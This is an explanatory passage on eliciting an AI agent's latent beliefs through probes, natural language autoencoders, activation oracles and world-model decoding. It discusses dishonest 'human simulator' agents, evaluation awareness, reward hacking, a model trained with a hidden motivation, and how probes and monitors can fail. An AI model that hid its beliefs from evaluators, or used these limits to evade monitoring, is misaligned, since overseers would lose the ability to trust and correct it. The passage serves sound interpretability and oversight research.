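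Rewarding answers that people judge to be correct may not train an agent to report what it believes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with a diamond guarded by a camera. Training could produce a "direct translator", which answers from the model's own knowledge, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. Both answer correctly when the footage is accurate, so both would be rewarded. If a thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

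One proposed solution was to reward a model for answering differently in two situations with identical footage, since a human simulator would give the same answer in both. But a dishonest model could earn this reward by choosing randomly among the explanations that fit the footage.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest agent and one that predicts its evaluators' verdicts can give the same answers throughout training, and so receive the same rewards. Their behaviour then differs only once the evaluators can no longer tell what is true. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces the dishonest agent, and it doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as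 reading activations.

### Honest answers that are false

Friedl and colleagues distinguish honesty (accurately reporting one's beliefs) from truthfulness (reporting what is true). One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. An AI that doesn't know about the fault will honestly report no wind, even in a gale. If it does know, it might still report no wind because its evaluators will check its answers against the gauge.

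The first AI needs better evidence, such as readings from a second station, while the second already has the relevant knowledge and needs a reason to report it. A complete solution to ELK would therefore fix only the second AI. Likewise, an agent that sincerely mistakes a production database for a test copy will say it is a test copy, however well it is questioned.

An agent's honest but mistaken answer can still prevent it from deleting a production database. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) concerns facts that the questioner cannot see, but a company usually knows which of its databases serve customers. If the agent honestly answers that the database is a test copy and the company's records list it as production, someone can stop the delete command. An agent that gave the answer it expected to find in the records would pass this check whatever it believed.

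## Reading a single belief from the model's activations

An agent that gives the answers its questioners expect can hide a belief from every method based on its output, but the belief may still show up in its activations. These are vectors, usually of several thousand numbers, that each layer of the model computes for each token and that later layers use to choose the next word. Researchers can train a probe to detect one piece of information in these vectors, or train another model to describe them in words. Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models, whose internals are public.

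### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent believes "this is the live system". They could build a probe in four steps:

1. They write pairs of transcripts that differ only in the evidence about the database. In one version, a query returns orders that customers placed today. In the other, the same query returns sample orders from a test script. They label the versions 1 (live) and 0 (test).
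2. They run the model on every transcript and record its activation vector h at one layer and one position, such as the last token before the agent chooses its next command.
3. They train the probe to predict the label from h.
4. They test the probe on pairs it has not seen.

The probe consists of a weight for each number in h, collected in a vector w, and an offset b. Its output is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

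The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

In a toy model whose activations have only three numbers, a probe might have w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5. If the live version gives h = (1.2, 0.3, 0.4), the total is 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.8, and p is 0.86. If the test version gives h = (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), the total is −1.0, and p is 0.27. The third number is the same in both, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

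Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, to make the probe's average logarithmic score as low as possible. For the live version, an output of 0.86 scores 0.15, and an output of 0.27 would score 1.31.

Researchers usually report the result on unseen examples as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen live example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen test example. Suppose three live examples score 0.86, 0.70 and 0.40, and three test examples score 0.55, 0.27 and 0.10. The live example has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair wrong gets 0.

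AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. A probe that gave every live example 0.51 and every test example 0.49 would have a perfect AUROC, but its scores would not be usable as probabilities. If the probe were calibrated, 86 percent of the examples it scored at 0.86 would be live, but that would not mean the model is 86 percent sure that each one is live.

The labels also record the truth about the database, which is not always what the model believes. To tell which of these a probe detects, researchers need cases where the agent is mistaken. For example, an agent might see today's orders early in a long run, then later overlook them and treat the database as disposable. A probe that reads the agent's belief should then indicate a test copy. If it indicates a live database, it may only be detecting the orders in the text, or the agent may have the right belief and not be using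 it. The probe can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Truth probes

Earlier probes looked for something more general, whether a model treats a statement as true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues trained such probes without any labels. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and looked for a probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻ made this quantity small:

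(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two outputs to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second rules out the trivial solution of always answering 0.5. It is 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.25 when both outputs are 0.5. Because the method needs no answers from people, it looked promising for questions that people can't answer.

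*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) trained probes on labelled statements about simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Probes trained on one subject often worked on others, which suggested that the models represent truth in a fairly general way.

Levinstein and Herrmann objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that such probes often failed on statements with "not" added. They also pointed out that properties other than truth meet the conditions of Burns and colleagues. For example, "most people believe this" could meet them, since most people who accept a statement reject its negation. A probe could then find what people would say instead of what the model believes, which is the difference between the human simulator and the direct translator in the diamond example.

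A probe for "this is the live system" has the same weakness. It should give a high score whether a transcript establishes that the database is live or that it is not a test copy. A probe that responds to the word "test" would fail in the second case.

### Probes for tests and real use

Evaluation awareness has become a common target for probes, partly because researchers can easily collect examples of both tests and ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used a simpler recipe than the one above. They took 16 pairs of short prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues (2025), in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then averaged the differences between the activations at the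 last token:

v = (1/16) Σ (h_real − h_evaluator)

After scaling v to length 1, they scored each new prompt by v·h. A higher score means the prompt's activations look more like those for a real user.

The probes were tested on 100 real user conversations from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of models' honesty. The test was repeated with ten random samples. In every model, the probes had an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer. A control with random directions supported the view that the result reflected more than a general property of the activations.

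However, other layers did much worse, and some fell below 0.5, especially in the Olmo models. The 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model had an AUROC of about 0.8 in its earliest layers and close to 0.5 after that. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead of using only the last one, its middle layers also separated the two kinds of prompt.

They also checked whether the probe scores matched the models' responses. GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 responses per model, on a scale from 0 to 3, for signs that the model thought it was being tested. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses got 0. The rank correlation between probe score and rating was below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction had a higher peak correlation than the probe.

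This is partly because the models so rarely mentioned a test. About 5 percent of Qwen3-32B's responses were rated above 0, so even a probe that ranked them perfectly would have reached a correlation of only about 0.39. The probe's highest correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.13 for a random direction. For Nemotron, 0.17 percent of responses were rated above 0, so the maximum is about 0.07. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the models that almost never mention tests.

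Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used 203 pairs of prompts to build probes for 11 models. He tested them on 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them describing evaluation and half deployment, and also asked each model directly which was which. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Highest AUROC | Depth of that layer | Correct when asked |
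|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38% | 50.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |

The probe on Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC of all 11 models, but the model did no better than guessing when asked. It gave a usable answer to only 60 percent of the items, so it may have had trouble with the format. Gemma 2 2B did better when asked than its probe did. The model was right 77 percent of the time, while the probe's AUROC of 0.756 would correspond to about 69 percent correct if its scores were normally distributed, so asking can recover information that a probe misses.

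AUROC did not consistently rise with model size. In Gemma 2 it fell with every increase in size, and in Qwen 2.5 it rose, fell and then partly recovered. These models are also much smaller and older than the agents in the incidents, so it isn't safe to extrapolate from them to those agents.

The AUROCs are somewhat inflated because Manek chose the best layer using the same 400 items he scored it on. With 200 items of each kind, chance alone typically shifts the AUROC at a single layer by about 0.03. The highest AUROC among several dozen layers would usually exceed 0.5 even if no layer contained the information, so Gemma 2 27B's 0.586 is weak evidence that any of its layers do. Choosing the layer on one set of items and scoring it on another would remove this bias.

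### Probes for users, permissions and tools

Models also represent features of the person they are talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on a Llama 2 chat model to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They displayed the results beside the conversation so users could see what the model had apparently inferred about them.

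Such traits are easier to label than what a user wants. To build a probe of intent, researchers would need many requests where they know what the user meant but the wording alone doesn't reveal it. For example, they could pair the request "clean up my desktop" with earlier messages that show whether the user wants to keep the old files.

Researchers have paid less attention to beliefs about permission and the state of tools. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) lists properties that researchers have looked for inside models, including truth, refusal, deception, political perspective, and location in space and time, but not permission or whether a command succeeded. Some newer probes target an agent's conduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by cheating on its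 task. Such a probe could flag an agent that knowingly cheats, but it might miss one that deletes a live database by mistake, because that agent isn't cheating.

The grid-game probes of Okcu and colleagues read whether a wall blocked the model's way, which is closer to tool state. A similar probe could help explain accidents like the one with Gemini CLI. Researchers would compare transcripts where the command to create a folder succeeded with ones where it failed, reading the activations just before the first file move. If the probe indicated that the folder was missing, the agent had probably registered the failure but not used the information. If it indicated that the folder existed, the agent more likely had a false belief.

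For permission, the two versions of a transcript could even contain the same words:

- "Dana owns the database and Lee owns the website. Dana approved the deletion."
- "Lee owns the database and Dana owns the website. Dana approved the deletion."

The owner approved only the first deletion. A probe that separates many such pairs must be responding to which name goes with which role.

### When a probe detects the topic

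Many probes have an easier task than reading a single belief, because their positive and negative examples differ in subject as well as in the belief. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect whether an agent believes it is on a live system, using transcripts from production work and from software testing. The production transcripts mention customers and outages, while the testing transcripts mention sample data. The probe may then give a high score to an agent that correctly believes it is on a test copy but is reading a message about yesterday's outage.

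The evaluation probes are vulnerable to this too. Heidari and colleagues compared ordinary chats with prompts from an honesty test, and the two sets differ in style and subject. Their random-direction control shows that an arbitrary direction wouldn't separate the prompts so well, but it doesn't rule out that the probe's direction tracks formal wording or talk about AI.

In Manek's results for Qwen 2.5 14B, the highest AUROC, 0.754, came from activations entering the first of 48 layers. At that point, the model has not yet combined information from different tokens, so averaging the vectors over the prompt reflects which tokens the prompt contains and how often. The score therefore can't come from a conclusion the model has drawn about its situation.

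Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and make it available earlier. A difference in vocabulary between the two kinds of item explains the 14B model's result better. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test items, which rules out memorisation as an explanation but not the difference in vocabulary.

Researchers can address this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only the fact that matters, as in the example with Dana and Lee. They can also train a second classifier on word counts alone. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence of a belief.

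### When the input changes

A probe can also work on examples that resemble its training data and fail on others. The classic case is the failure on negated statements. Another is the below-chance layers in the Olmo models, where an AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank real conversations as more test-like than tests. A monitor built on one of those layers would mostly flag the wrong conversations.

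An agent's transcripts can differ greatly from the data a probe was trained on. Researchers might train a probe on transcripts of a few hundred words and then apply it to an agent that has taken 1,800 actions and whose software has replaced much of its history with a summary. A good score on unseen short transcripts is weak evidence that the probe will work in this setting. A more useful test would leave whole categories out of training, for instance by training on databases and testing on file systems, or by training on the first 50 actions of each run and testing on later ones.

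Further training of the language model can also make a probe outdated. Heidari and colleagues extracted the evaluation direction at four stages of the Olmo models' training and compared the directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical. The similarity between the base model and the later stages was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. Among the later stages, it was at least 0.998. A developer might therefore be able to keep a probe through the later stages but should rebuild it after the first round of fine-tuning. The results may differ for other models or beliefs.

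### When the probe works out the answer

A probe may fit its training labels even if the model has no corresponding belief. With 5,000 numbers in h and only 400 training transcripts, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones. Testing the probe on new transcripts exposes most of this memorising, unless they share details with the training transcripts.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed this by giving each word an arbitrary label and training a second probe to predict it. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent such labels, so a high score on this control task must come from the probe memorising them. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

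In the database example, researchers could label each of 50 database names by tossing a coin and use the same names in training and testing. Suppose the probe is 95 percent accurate at telling live databases from test ones and 90 percent accurate at predicting the coin-toss labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 5 percentage points. The probe could have reached 95 percent by memorising which names belong to live databases, so the researchers should test it on names it hasn't seen.

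More complex probes can compute answers that the model never computed. Suppose the activations contain today's date and the date of the newest order, but the model never compares them. A probe with several layers could learn to compare the dates and output "live". That would be correct about the database, even though the model never concluded that the database was live. Linear probes are less able to do this, and a probe built by averaging the differences within pairs, as Heidari and colleagues did, is less able still.

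Even with good controls, a probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Manek treats his probes as evidence that information is accessible, not that it affects what the model does. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, a method called steering.

### Natural language autoencoders

Pierucci and colleagues point out that probes need labels, so researchers can use them to find only distinctions they can already name. For example, an investigator who probes for whether an agent believes it is in a live or a test environment would miss the belief that it is on a staging copy. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of text, so researchers don't need to choose a question in advance.

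Anthropic builds an NLA from three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model, which stays fixed, processes a text and produces an activation h.
2. The verbalizer receives h and writes a description.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a new activation, ĥ.

Training aims to make ĥ as close to h as possible, which requires the description to preserve information about h. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026), the loss is the squared distance between ĥ and h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

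When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about a hungry man and a carrot, the description of its activations at the end of the first line showed that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". In a blackmail test, a description included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had not voiced any suspicion.

Much of the style of such a sentence comes from the verbalizer's training, so the sentence isn't a transcript of Claude's thoughts. Dubach explains that Anthropic first trained the verbalizer on text from another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which it had asked to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like. A penalty then kept later descriptions close to this style. Without it, the verbalizer might have developed a code that only the reconstructor could decode. The suspicion in the sentence may reflect something in the activation, but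 the first-person voice probably doesn't.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. For example, the descriptions could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context.

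Dubach reports that, after training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. The text didn't convey the remaining 20 to 40 percent in a form the reconstructor could use. A belief that takes up little of the activation could be part of what is missing, so the model may have had a suspicion even if the description doesn't mention one.

NLA descriptions can also include made-up details. In an example from Anthropic, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. A reader can catch this error by checking the text, but has no text to check when the description is of the agent's belief that a database is disposable. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm them with other methods.

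One such confirmation involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The descriptions helped researchers find the training data that caused this. Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Automated investigators with an NLA identified the motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without access to the training data. Investigators without an NLA succeeded in less than 3 percent.

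Anthropic's figures for evaluation awareness need the same caution as the probe results. The descriptions showed signs of awareness on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, compared with less than 1 percent of the time in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The difference could mean that the model recognises tests, but the coding problems also differ from the conversations in subject and format. Real coding work on similar problems would be a better comparison.

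An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, so describing the activation at every token of a 100,000-token transcript would require generating tens of millions of tokens. An investigator therefore has to choose a few positions, such as the last token before each destructive command, and may miss the moment when the agent formed its belief.

### Activation oracles and word scores

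Activation oracles, which Anthropic introduced in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. An investigator gives the oracle an activation from the agent and a question, such as "Does the model think this database is live?" The oracle answers in words, as an NLA does, but the investigator can ask about a specific belief, as with a probe. The oracle learns from questions with known answers, such as those about the text that produced an activation.

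Unlike a copy of the agent, which would read the whole transcript and could work out a new answer from it, the oracle receives only activations. But it is still a language model, and it may produce a plausible answer when the activation doesn't contain one, or pick up a suggestion from the question. Asking the same question about an unrelated activation helps check for this. If the oracle still answers that the model thinks the database is live, its answer doesn't depend on the agent's activations. Investigators can also try the opposite wording, or test the oracle on pairs of transcripts where they control the evidence.

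An oracle could do well on its training questions without learning to report the model's beliefs, because those questions mostly concern facts that people can verify. For example, it could learn to report what the text says about a database but not what the model concluded from that text.

Anthropic's template lens, or T-lens, scores individual words rather than producing sentences. For each word, researchers average the activations that come just before it across a large body of text. The lens then scores the word by how strongly a new activation resembles that average. For example, the word "production" gets a high score if the activation before a delete command closely resembles its average.

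The T-lens outputs only a score for a single word, so its output can't include an invented detail such as a white jacket. This also makes the score hard to interpret. A high score for "simulation" could mean that the agent believes it is in a simulation, has just rejected the idea, or is reading a file that mentions one. Comparing the score at the same point in two versions of a transcript that differ only in the evidence would help separate these possibilities.

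When an NLA and the T-lens indicate similar concepts, Anthropic treats the agreement as meaningful evidence in its incident investigations. Agreement makes it less likely that the NLA's output is spurious, but it adds little evidence that the concept is a belief, because both tools read the same activations and would both pick up a topic that the agent is merely reading about. Anthropic applied both tools to the Claude Mythos 5 incident and obtained only weak evidence about whether the model's statements matched its internal state.

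The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also translates activations into words. It estimates which words an activation makes more likely later in the model's output, so it relies on the activation's effects rather than its resemblance to other activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of the positions used to compute the lens added a lot of noise. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In preliminary tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, which could include an assumption about the environment that the agent never writes down.

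### Use in monitoring

Demand for these tools is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team has therefore shifted from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

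Methods that inspect activations can already help catch problems that monitoring a model's output might miss, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary defence. In its incident investigations, Anthropic likewise places the most trust in the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

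## Reading the agent's whole model of its environment

A probe can indicate whether an agent believes a database is live. But whether the agent expects a deletion to do lasting harm also depends on its other beliefs, such as whether a backup exists and what the delete command does. A world model combines such beliefs into a set of linked variables that describe the environment and a rule for how actions change them. If researchers could read the whole model, they could work out what the agent expects its next command to do and compare that with what the command would really do.

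In the notation of the belief update, a world model is a pair:

( b(s), P̂(s′ | s, a) )

The first part of the agent's model is its state estimate, b(s), which is the belief state described earlier. The second is its transition function, the agent's own version of the transition probabilities, written P̂ because it may differ from the true P. A probe for one belief reads only a small part of b(s) and none of P̂.

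Some researchers use "world model" for the state estimate alone. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, leave the effects of actions to future work. In their example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner using camera images. The network contains a world model if a simple function can turn its activations into the robot's position on a floor plan. They also require that no equally simple function can read the position from the camera image itself. If one could, finding the position in the activations would reveal little about what the network has learned.

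### A file move that goes wrong

Suppose an agent has to move a report into a new archive folder. It plans to create the folder, copy the report into it and delete the original. The first command fails. The table shows the true state at that point and what a decoder should output for two different agents:

| Variable | Truth | Agent that registered the failure | Agent that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
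| The archive folder exists | No | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The folder contains a copy of the report | No | 0 | 0 |
| The original is gone | No | 0 | 0 |
| A backup exists | No | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the folder doesn't exist, the copy will fail but the deletion will still work. So if the agent continues with its plan, it will lose the report unless the copy succeeds or there is a backup. The agent that missed the failure puts the chance of a loss at 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. It is therefore 0.9995 confident that the report will survive, which meets the 0.999 threshold from the database example even though the loss is certain. The agent that registered the failure puts the chance of a loss at 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5 percent, and has good reason to stop.

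Suppose a third agent knows the folder is missing but thinks the copy command creates missing folders. It has the same state estimate as the agent that registered the failure, but it will go on to delete the original. A decoder that outputs only the four probabilities can't distinguish these two agents. To do so, it would also have to output the rule each agent applies to the copy command.

Separate probabilities also leave out how the variables are linked. Suppose a connection drops during the move, and the agent gives a 50 percent chance that the copy exists and a 50 percent chance that the original is gone. If it believes that either both steps happened or neither did, it expects the report to be safe. If it treats the steps as independent, it should assign a 25 percent chance that the original is gone and no copy exists. To distinguish these beliefs, the decoder needs a probability for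 each combination of values. Four true-or-false variables have 16 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion.

Okcu and colleagues decoded the agent's location, the key and the door separately in their grid game, then combined the three results and excluded impossible states. This enforces the game's hard rules but can miss weaker links between the variables.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

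The best-known evidence that a network can form a state estimate comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. After the model had trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top choice of move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. The rate was still only 0.02 percent when the training data left out all games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

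The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong. A probe with an extra layer got 1.7 percent wrong at the best point in the network, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe reported a different disc on one square. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, so the model was applying what it had learned to positions it could never have seen.

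Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so the same black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with 75 percent when the labels were colours. A decoder for a computer agent could fail for the same reason. If an agent sorts databases by whether it may change them, a probe for "production" would do poorly even though the agent distinguishes the databases well.

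The decoded board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about halfway through a game, the model often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it had worked out the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler method may be enough late in the game, when most of the board is full. Editing the model's internal board still changed its endgame predictions as expected, so it seems to use both methods.

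The finding extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy using an unsupervised method.

### Probabilities in the activations

Unlike an Othello player, who always knows the position, an agent may have to track several possible states of its environment. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) examined whether activations contain a full probability distribution over hidden states.

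One of their examples is a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. The observer should therefore give a probability of 2/3 that the random digit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the next digit is also a 1, it must be the random digit, and the observer then knows exactly where the source is in its cycle.

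The general rule is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η lists the probabilities of the hidden states and x is the new symbol. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of producing x and moving to each next state. This is the earlier belief update without actions, with the rescaling written out as the denominator.

Shai and colleagues trained small networks on the output of such sources and calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after each sequence. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and for one source the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear regression from the network's activations to these beliefs reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the pattern disappeared, so the regression wasn't creating it.

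Another source had 36 possible belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between the decoded beliefs closely matched the distances between the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.95) but were only weakly related to differences in next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs only by combining activations from all layers, so a decoder that reads one layer may miss part of a world model.

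An agent's doubt about whether a folder exists might therefore be readable as a probability. But the researchers could train their decoder only because they knew the source exactly and could calculate the ideal belief for each sequence. Nobody can calculate the ideal belief for an agent's transcript from a company's computer.

### Recovering a model from choices

It may also be possible to recover a transition function without reading activations. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that an agent's choices determine an approximate transition function for its environment if four assumptions hold:

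- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state.
- For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, with n greater than 1.

The proof includes an algorithm for extracting the model. Suppose an evaluator wants to know the probability p that a command succeeds, according to the agent's choices:

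1. The evaluator gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It runs the command m times and gets at most r successes, or it runs it m times and gets more than r.
2. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two.
3. The evaluator repeats this for every r from 0 to m.
4. At low values of r, a competent agent bets on more than r successes. It switches once "at most r" becomes the better bet, which happens at the median number of successes.
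5. The evaluator divides that number by m to estimate p.

If an optimal agent switches at r = 7 with m = 10, p must lie between about 0.65 and 0.74. A switch at r = 70 with m = 100 narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. When δ is small and n is large, the error in the estimate of p shrinks in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n. An agent therefore needs a more accurate model to be competent at longer goals. By contrast, Richens and colleagues show that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

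They also tested the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the competence assumption, but the average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail in the accidents described earlier. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy does not see the full state, and one that permanently deletes data cannot return to the earlier state. An agent's choices can also fail to show whether it expects rare failures. With 100 attempts, an optimal agent would make the same choices whether a command never fails or fails once in 200 times.

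The theorem also concerns the true transition function, which a competent agent must have learned approximately. To recover a mistaken model, an evaluator must instead assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs. The same algorithm then returns the agent's model, including its errors. But this assumption also fails when an agent walks into a wall it has correctly reported, as the one in the grid game did.

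### Maps of a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a state estimate in GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model. The model had to reach a goal square in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, which were shown in full in its prompt. The researchers trained a probe to predict a cell's contents from the model's activations and the cell's coordinates, then applied it to every cell to produce a map of the grid.

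On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with an extra layer classified 75.7 percent of cells correctly, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The resulting maps showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, usually as patches of several cells, but located walls poorly.

Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 57.9 percent of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on its decoded map. These mistakes could come from a false belief about the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the matches may be coincidence, however, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map overall, so the probe evidently missed some of the agent's information about the grid.

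The accuracy of the maps fell from 75 percent before the model reasoned to 60 percent afterwards, while its next move became easier to decode. The drop may mean that the model no longer needed the whole map at the last token, not that it had forgotten the grid. The full grid was still in its prompt, and it could look at any cell again.

Arghal and colleagues showed the model the whole grid partly because agents, including ones based on frontier models, performed poorly when they could see only part of it. Showing the whole grid makes the experiment easier to interpret, but it leaves out the hidden states that cause many accidents.

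### Incoherent world models

A probe can accurately decode the current state from a network's activations even if the network's world model is flawed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations. By these measures, the networks seemed to have learned an accurate map.

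The researchers then applied a test they call sequence compression. Two routes to the same intersection leave a driver with the same options, so a network that knows the map should accept the same continuations after either route. They also forced the networks off their chosen routes by replacing some turns with the legal turn the network ranked lowest. The table shows the results for three kinds of training route:

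| Training routes | Current intersection decoded correctly | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 6% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 4% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | at least 99% |

The researchers drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. They had found an accurate state estimate with the probe, but the network's transition function was wrong in many places. In the file example, copying the report and deleting the original leaves the same files as moving it in one step, so an agent with a coherent model should expect the same commands to work after either.

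The opposite error is to treat different states as the same. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls this state aliasing and warns that an agent's predictions can then silently diverge from reality. An agent would make this error if it represented a folder it had created the same way as a folder it had failed to create.

Training data seem to matter a great deal. Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games was good at recognising when two openings lead to the same board, while the one trained on championship games missed most such pairs. Expert games and shortest paths cover only a narrow part of what can happen. An agent trained mostly on commands that succeed might have similar gaps in what it expects after a failure.

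General-purpose language models had the same weakness. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle it received but scored only 0.21 on compression. The best of the eight models that Vafa and colleagues tested scored 0.53. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier.

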